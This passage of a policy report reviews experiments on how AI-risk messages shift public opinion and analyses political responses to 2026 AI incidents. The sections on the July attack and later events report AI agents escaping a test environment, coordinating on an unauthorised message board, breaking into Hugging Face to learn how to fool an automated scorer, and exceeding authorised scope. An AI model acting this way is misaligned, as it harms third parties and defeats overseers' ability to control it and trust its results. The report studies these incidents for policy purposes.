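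Pooling makes smaller effects detectable because it enlarges one of the groups. With about 1,830 people who read a forecast and 610 who did not, the smallest detectable effect falls to 0.13 standard deviations. This may be partly why concern rose in the pooled comparison. But that comparison tests whether reading about AI and jobs has an effect, not whether the date matters.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

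The complaint that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, such as biased decisions and deepfakes, is partly a claim about public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments in 2024. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, or saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not tone.

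Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the headlines also slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause present harms. In all conditions of the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

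One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They asked the question again in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could be chance. Judging by the reported *p*-value, the true effect in that experiment probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. This is strong evidence against a fall as large as the earlier one, though a small fall remains possible.

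Rating scales are a fairly weak test of whether one concern distracts from another, because people can rate every danger highly. Concerns crowd each other out when something is scarce, such as front-page space or research money. Asking people to divide $100 between preventing biased hiring software and preventing a loss of control over AI would force them to trade one off against the other. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in their earlier experiments, but their published analysis focuses on the separate ratings.

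The critics also worry about distraction in institutions. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers would have to examine budgets and committee agendas to study those effects.

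### Articles about benefits and risks

Longer texts seem to have larger effects than short ones. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested single sentences and pictures in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no sentence, 59% among those who saw one about AI improving lives, and 55% among those who saw one that mentioned the end of humanity.

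An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used mock news articles of just over 400 words. In May 2024, 829 Americans read about the benefits of AI for health, work, public safety and education, 877 read about its risks in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article about benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the article about risks lowered it by 0.67.

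The article about risks also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, made them more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and slightly reduced their trust in science. The article about benefits had no significant effect on any of these. A government that wanted public support for precaution would therefore gain more support by describing the risks than the benefits, but it might reduce public trust in the scientists whose advice it needs.

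The increase in support for regulation may be consistent with Menon and Zhang's null result. If answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a rise of 0.21 would be 0.14 standard deviations, slightly less than Menon and Zhang could reliably detect. The questions also differed. People can say that regulation is important without agreeing to pay for anything, while a basic income means higher taxes and limits on automation may mean higher prices.

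A flaw in the *Science Communication* experiment could have affected its results. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page, but this rule removed nobody from the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may have had different opinions about AI to begin with. Each article also combined so many claims that nobody can tell which ones changed people's minds.

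### Why AI has not divided voters

Political parties often campaign on issues that divide the electorate, but few have campaigned much on AI. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Their discussion paper, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, has not yet been peer reviewed.

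Participants in three groups read different versions of a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. The politician promised growth and new jobs in the optimistic version, predicted job losses and promised to protect workers in the pessimistic one, and combined the two messages in the balanced one. These participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, which policies they favoured, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions that matched the statements.

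In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the statements changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

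The pessimistic statement made people want the government to act, but it was less clear what they wanted it to do. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution and education by similar amounts. Readers of the pessimistic statement were, however, more likely to favour a tax on robots than readers of the optimistic one. A politician who alarms voters about AI may therefore increase demand for government action without gaining much support for her own programme.

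Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but a campaigner with a gloomy message has no reason to think the message would put people off. The falls of 3 and 3.5 points are close to the smallest that a study with groups of this size could reliably detect, so their true size is uncertain.

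The paper attributes the lack of division to the fact that the statements mostly weakened the opinions people already had. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the pessimistic one mainly increased concern about jobs among optimists. A party that wants to rally its own side gains little from speeches that move its opponents towards the centre and leave its supporters where they were. Voters also do not know whether they will gain or lose from AI, so it is hard for a party to decide which of them to appeal to.

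A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 likewise found that AI was not a polarised issue, although trust in scientists differed by party. AI could still become polarised if the parties take opposite sides, because many voters follow their own party when that happens. An experiment with a fictitious politician cannot measure how strong that effect would be.

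Battiston and colleagues also found that about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% did. Part of the gap may be because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only on the survey's last page. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the statements affected signing.

About two months later the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. They suggest that a single text has only a brief effect, and point out that in the meantime Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen. But the follow-up was too small to show that the effects had vanished. With around 750 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. The largest original effect on demand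 for intervention was 6.7 points, so the follow-up would probably have missed an effect half that size.

### Message tests, a public talk and focus groups

Campaigners often use quicker methods than a large experiment. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from giving every message a high score, and it measures how much more compelling one message is than another, as well as their order.

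Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall and came last or second last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put them fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives.

The test compared 18 messages with each other but did not measure whether any of them changed people's opinions. The Change.org petitions also suggest that people are poor judges of what would make them act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average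 for mental health.

The study's sponsors have an interest in the subject. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk. But the ranking does not obviously suit campaigners who worry most about extinction, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely.

A study of a talk at Harvard points the other way, but is much weaker evidence. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a March 2026 talk where Soares presented the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin raised objections. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded,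 rose from 50% to 70%.

That rise looks larger than it was, because people chose between wide bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and even beforehand their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in an earlier survey, though the questions differed slightly. There was no control group, and the speaker helped write the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the argument had not convinced them, the results exaggerate its effect.

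Kestin and Soares list most of these problems themselves. In their most interesting result, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. This suggests that the argument has the largest effect when people first encounter it, but the groups are tiny.

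Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophic risk believable. This worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that risks which had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

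A real incident may well be more convincing than an executive's prediction, especially to people who distrust the executive. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. The change in reactions may also reflect differences between the people tested. To find out how much the incident contributed, Engagious would have to randomly assign people to two scripts that were identical except for the Hugging Face story.

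Participants in the July groups also supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems and a switch to turn them off in a crisis. If larger experiments confirm this, a minister could win support for many safeguards without first persuading voters that AI might cause a catastrophe.

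### How to design a better test

People form opinions about AI over months, from many sources that contradict each other. In a better experiment, researchers would send participants an article every week for two months instead of a single text. One group would read about AI's risks, another about its benefits, and a control group about something unrelated, such as housing. Everyone would have the same amount to read, so researchers could use the same attention checks for all three groups.

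Another group should read both sides, since a real campaign soon meets opposition. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) did this on a small scale by showing some of their 1,035 participants tweets with competing views of AI image generators. The opposing text must be well argued. Engagious tested a script in favour of AI and concluded that its arguments were weak, but the test would have been fairer if enthusiasts had written the script.

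Researchers also need several versions of each message, so that one clumsy sentence doesn't determine the result. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used three versions of each of two types of frame. Before the main experiments, the researchers ran a pilot survey on how people define AI, because earlier research had shown that many had little idea what it is. Without a shared definition, one person may answer a question about regulating AI with chatbots in mind while another is thinking of robots.

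The most expensive improvement is a delayed follow-up with enough people. To detect a change of three points on a question that divides people evenly, each group needs about

2 × (2.8 × 50 ÷ 3)² ≈ 4,400 people.

Asking the same question before the experiment makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can then adjust for each person's initial answer. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number of participants needed in each group falls by about half, to 2,200. But if only a quarter of participants return after two months, researchers have to recruit nearly 9,000 for each group. Paying people well to come back would probably be cheaper than recruiting that many.

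At the follow-up, the researchers should ask people to name the country's most important problems before mentioning AI, because answering many questions about AI makes the subject seem important. They should also record whether people take an action, such as emailing their representative or giving part of their fee to a campaign, and match this to what each person read. Few people act, so this also requires large groups. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% in the share of people signing a petition would take about 5,300 people per group.

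Some of the most influential messages are real events. Researchers cannot assign these at random, but they can compare opinion before and after an event if somebody was already measuring it. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automatic survey that asks a few Americans every day whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from 8,551 people, or about eleven people a day. That is far too few to show how opinion changed on the day after an incident. Even comparing the three months before an incident with the three months after would reliably detect only a change of about 6 points or more on a yes-or-no question, and by then other news would also have affected people's views.

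## Acting after an incident, with the record of 2026

Political scientists have studied what governments did after oil spills, earthquakes and reactor accidents. Their work matters to anyone who would rather wait for an AI incident than act on a forecast, because they are assuming that an incident will lead to good decisions.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington to find out why Congress takes up some subjects and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he describes three streams that run mostly independently. In the first, people notice problems. In the second, specialists work on proposals, often for years and sometimes before anyone has a use for them. The third is politics, which includes elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the three come together,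 a "policy window" opens, and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

Some policy windows open on schedule, such as after an election, and others open because of a disaster. Both kinds soon close, because officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or may fail to agree and turn to something else.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland describes a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, it is concentrated on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He found that attention in Congress rose after such events and then fell, and that an event had more effect when an organised group was ready to explain it and press for a remedy.

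Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989, and President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, 512 days later. Much of the Act came from bills that had failed before the spill.

A simple model shows why a finished draft matters so much. If attention halves at a steady rate after its peak, then

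length of the window = half-life × log₂(peak attention ÷ attention a bill needs).

Suppose attention peaks at eight times the level needed to pass a bill, then halves every 30 days. It will stay high enough for 90 days, so a committee that takes four months to write a bill will be too late. An event that drew twice as much attention would add only 30 days, while a draft written beforehand would save all four months.

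### The argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that any such window will open in time for AGI. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. These students could see the smoke too, but the others looked calm and they didn't want to be the one who panicked.

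Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicts that AGI will have no equivalent. Each advance will impress some people, others will explain it away, and respectable people will still call alarm premature. He adds that even a technology's inventors can be badly wrong about its timing. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903.

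Mark Granovetter's threshold model (1978) shows why common knowledge could matter in a legislature. Suppose ten senators would each support an emergency bill once enough colleagues had done so. If the first needs nobody else, the second needs one colleague, the third needs two, and so on, all ten end up supporting it. If the second senator needs two colleagues instead of one, only the first supports the bill and it fails, although an opinion poll of the ten would look almost the same.

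Katja Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often respond to dangers without any such signal. The ozone case supports her, since several governments banned CFC aerosols while the link between CFCs and ozone loss was still a hypothesis. Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute, because nobody can say whether a response came "in time" until AGI arrives. But it implies that many influential people will still call alarm premature after a serious incident, and we can check that against the record of 2026.

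### The July attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced the models' usual refusals to do so. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the height of the attack to 11–13 July. About 700 agents took part, after communicating on an improvised, unauthorised message board.

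Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, when neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had done it, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's first account needed correcting. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The correction was important because looking for answers is a narrower aim than trying to deceive an examiner.

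OpenAI also had warnings before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on duty decided the test could continue. An internal team had noticed some of the same behaviour about a month earlier.

The attack meets most of Birkland's conditions, but the public and policymakers did not learn about it all at once. They first heard that there had been a break-in, then who was behind it, and only six weeks later how it had happened. The attack also did not cut off any service that ordinary people would have missed.

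Other incidents followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta reported a similar problem. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Sanders said in his December speech that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's healthcare system, an incident the Australian prime minister had revealed in September. By autumn, politicians were responding to several incidents, so it is hard to say what the first alone would have achieved.

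### What happened in the next 142 days

The table counts days from 13 July. The last column shows whether the text, plan or legal power behind each response existed before July.

| Date in 2026 | Days | Event | Status | Prepared before July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | 3 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Disclosure | – |
| 21 July | 8 | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | Disclosure | – |
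| Early August | About 20–30 | American government starts security reviews of new models | Voluntary | Unclear |
| 18 August | 36 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary | No published plan |
| About 24 August | 42 | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Binding | Yes, an existing power |
| 26 August | 44 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish reports | Voluntary | No |
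| 31 August | 49 | Anthropic reports pausing some riskier training and tests | Voluntary | No published plan |
| September | 50–79 | California adopts new AI laws | Binding | Probably, as bills |
| 12 September | 61 | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises to admit outside evaluators | Voluntary | No |
| 23 September | 72 | Sanders introduces a bill to ban superintelligence | Proposed | No published text |
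| By 25 September | 74 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary | No published plan |
| 28 September | 77 | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | No published plan |
| 29 September | 78 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary | No published text |
| 3 November | 113 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election | Fixed date |
| 2 December | 142 | Sanders calls AI a national emergency in the Senate | No legal effect | – |

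The companies acted first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These were real sacrifices, but each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. OpenAI paused again in September in response to later events. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

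The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court can enforce it, and on Kingdon's account it could even make a law less likely, because a policy window often closes once officials feel they have done something.

Alabama's attorney general could act early because he already had the power to demand documents. California's legislators normally have to introduce bills by February and finish voting by the end of August, so the laws adopted in September were probably introduced before the attack, though legislators could have amended them afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also already investigating AI companies. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that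 this inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure, so it was not a response to the attack.

This is only weak evidence for the theory that governments adopt what somebody has already prepared. A legislature can hardly write and pass a new law in 142 days, so almost any binding measure in that period would have had to come from something older. For the same reason, Congress should not be judged too harshly for its speed. The Oil Pollution Act was still a year from becoming law 142 days after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, although the Senate had already passed a version of it. No comparable AI bill had passed either house by 2 December.

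### The bill to ban superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal of the year is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Some reckless breaches could bring up to 20 years in prison.

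Two of these provisions could have unintended effects. A ban on modifying systems during the pause might prevent a developer from repairing a fault in one that people were already using. Because the pause would last until the department was fully staffed, its length would depend partly on how quickly a president filled the posts and Congress funded them. A hostile Senate could extend the pause by refusing to confirm the secretary.

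Sanders's speech did not advance the bill. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that only the president can declare a national emergency, that no vote followed, and that the bill has stayed in committee since September. Sanders was preparing for a window, in Kingdon's terms, that he knew would open in January. He plans to reintroduce the bill then, when Democrats will decide which bills receive a vote and which executives have to testify.

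### Why Congress noticed in September

OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, but the most urgent reaction in Congress came seven weeks later. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and given up his shares, wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. AI company employees also called for restraint in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

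The summer recess does not explain the delay, because members were still away when they responded to Coxon. His warning seems to have shown them why the attack mattered, which the technical details had not. A senator who read about a computer security breach in July could have left it to the specialists, but that would have been harder after the builders said they feared for their lives.

But insiders had warned before, in June 2024, when current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter mentioned human extinction but produced nothing like this response. The warning alone had little effect on Congress in 2024, and so did the incident alone in August 2026. Most likely, each made the other more believable, though the comparison is only suggestive because AI had also become much more capable in those two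 years. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours strong regulation, also names the attack and Coxon's resignation as the events that did most to build support in Congress.

Fear of job losses does not explain the timing well. Sanders's office had already warned in an October 2025 report that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and employment did not change suddenly in the second week of September. Worry about work may still have made voters more willing to listen.

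The election calendar gave candidates a reason to take a position on AI but left little time to legislate. The House had four working days left before a six-week break, and many Democrats spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027. Solender describes lawmakers as still at the "concepts of a plan" stage. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) lists several proposals, including a bill requiring developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and a Senate plan for mandatory testing whose text was still unpublished.

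Data centres drew more practical attention than rogue agents. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many people near proposed sites fear higher bills. The only AI-related measure the Republican leadership scheduled for the House floor that week concerned data centres.

### What voters knew and wanted

Most Americans polled were uneasy about AI. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. Sanders told the Senate that 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI.

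They knew much less about the incidents. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the break-in, which suggests that the attack did not frighten the public the way a reactor accident would. But the groups were too small to measure national awareness, and the news became much bigger in September.

The election result also does not show that voters wanted a ban on superintelligence. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), using Associated Press and *New York Times* counts, reported that by the morning after the vote Democrats had won at least 228 House seats and 54 Senate seats, with some races undecided. In the exit poll by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor in their vote, about as many said the same of corruption, and the economy was the top issue. St. George (2026), in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*,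 mentions prices, corruption and Iran. Another analysis by CBS News (2026) treats the vote largely as a judgement on President Trump and the economy. The summary of PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which surveyed about 80,000 voters, emphasises young people's move away from the Republicans but does not attribute it to AI.

In mid-September, a week after Coxon's warning, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026).

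Data centres were the AI issue that mattered most to voters. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of respondents called them a major factor, though not the most important one. People can call any number of issues major, so this does not show how many votes data centres changed. Giella reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, but campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where they expect to win. Gallup's national figure, which is a better guide to public opinion, still shows 70% opposed to a data centre in their area.

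Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the swing against the Republicans, which may be right if AI includes data centres. Those voters do not necessarily support a treaty on superintelligence, because someone who objects to her electricity bill might be satisfied if the company paid for its own power station.

### Whether 2026 had a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's argument predicted the response of governments fairly well and that of the companies less well. Several American politicians stayed calm, like the bystanders in the smoke-filled room. Trump said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that emergency legislation would lose the race to China. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that they simply thought Coxon was wrong.

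Expressing alarm about AI became respectable faster than Yudkowsky's essay would have led anyone to expect. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours, and leading members of both parties spoke openly about AI escaping human control. If fear of looking foolish had been the only problem, this should have largely solved it.

The remaining conflict was mostly over interests and beliefs. Johnson thought, or at least said, that China was the greater danger. He was not keeping quiet out of embarrassment. An alarm can let everybody know that others have noticed the danger, but it cannot make them agree on what to do. The evidence is also more about danger than timing, since a person can accept that today's agents are hard to control and still expect AGI in 2050. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that five months of discussion and a voluntary accord are what he meant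 by a failure to act.

The new Congress will be a harder test. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so with the 54 seats they had on the morning after the election, Democrats would need six Republicans to pass one. Trump posted a picture of a red cap with "VETO" on it, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats would need thirteen Republican senators to reach 67.

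### What to have ready before the next incident

Wiblin advises people who want strong rules to draft them now, because the next shock may make politicians much more willing to act. He expects legislators who know little about AI to join the debate then, the public to want a simple message, and angry voters to see harm to AI companies as a benefit of a law. A careful draft would be most valuable in those conditions but also hardest to defend, so its writers need sponsors in both parties before the shock.

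They can try smaller measures in the meantime. Wiblin suggests whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting, and rules against model theft, all of which may already have broad support. Congress could attach some of them to spending bills, which a president finds hard to veto. It can also question company staff under oath without the president's approval.

How much a reporting duty helps depends on which event triggers it. OpenAI found evidence of its responsibility on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so a rule that required a report within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident would have changed nothing. If the 72 hours had started with the alert on 27 June, a report would have been due on 30 June, eight days before the main part of the attack began. Companies should therefore have to report a system's escape from its restrictions even when nobody outside the company has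 been harmed. That would produce many reports of trivial faults, and the agency receiving them would need enough engineers to recognise the serious ones.

An independent investigator should also be in place before an incident. METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's account, which is a good argument for outside inquiry. But OpenAI chose them, supplied the material, and limited their study to 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings of May and June. OpenAI's own report covered those months but left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

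The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is a possible model for an AI incident board. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines and can demand evidence. Courts cannot use its conclusions about the cause of a crash in claims for damages, which makes companies somewhat less afraid of those conclusions. It cannot write rules, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations in writing within 90 days, whereas nobody had to respond to the findings of the Crimson Contagion exercise. An AI board would need different skills, and it would need faster access to evidence because a company can delete records much more easily than it can hide a wrecked aircraft.

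### The danger of haste

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 shows how acting after an incident can go wrong. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, after several other attacks that newspapers had covered heavily. The Home Secretary announced new restrictions within days. The House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in one day in June, and it became law on 25 July.

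The Act banned four types of dog, only one of which, the pit bull, was at all common in Britain. British kennel authorities did not recognise the pit bull as a breed, so courts had to decide whether a dog looked enough like one, and the owner had to prove that it did not. Judges had to order the destruction of dogs that had hurt nobody. Parliament gave judges some discretion in 1997, six years later.

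It is doubtful that the ban made people safer. Klaassen and colleagues (1996) compared bites treated in a hospital emergency department before the Act and two years after it, and found little sign of improvement. The RSPCA, an animal welfare charity that opposes such bans, reported in 2016 that dogs had killed 30 people since 1991, and that 21 of the deaths involved types the Act did not ban. Nobody knows how many attacks pit bulls would have made without the ban. But legislators had based it on an outward feature that was easy to name in a speech and only loosely related to the danger.

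A threshold based on training compute could have the same fault. The Sanders and Casar bill at least lets the secretary change the number each year, whereas the Dangerous Dogs Act did not let judges make an exception for a harmless dog. Drafters can also add an expiry date, but this is weaker than it looks because legislators can later remove it. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an end date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A law written after an AI incident would be easier to correct if it also required a named person outside the responsible agency to measure its effects and report on them before the vote on renewal.
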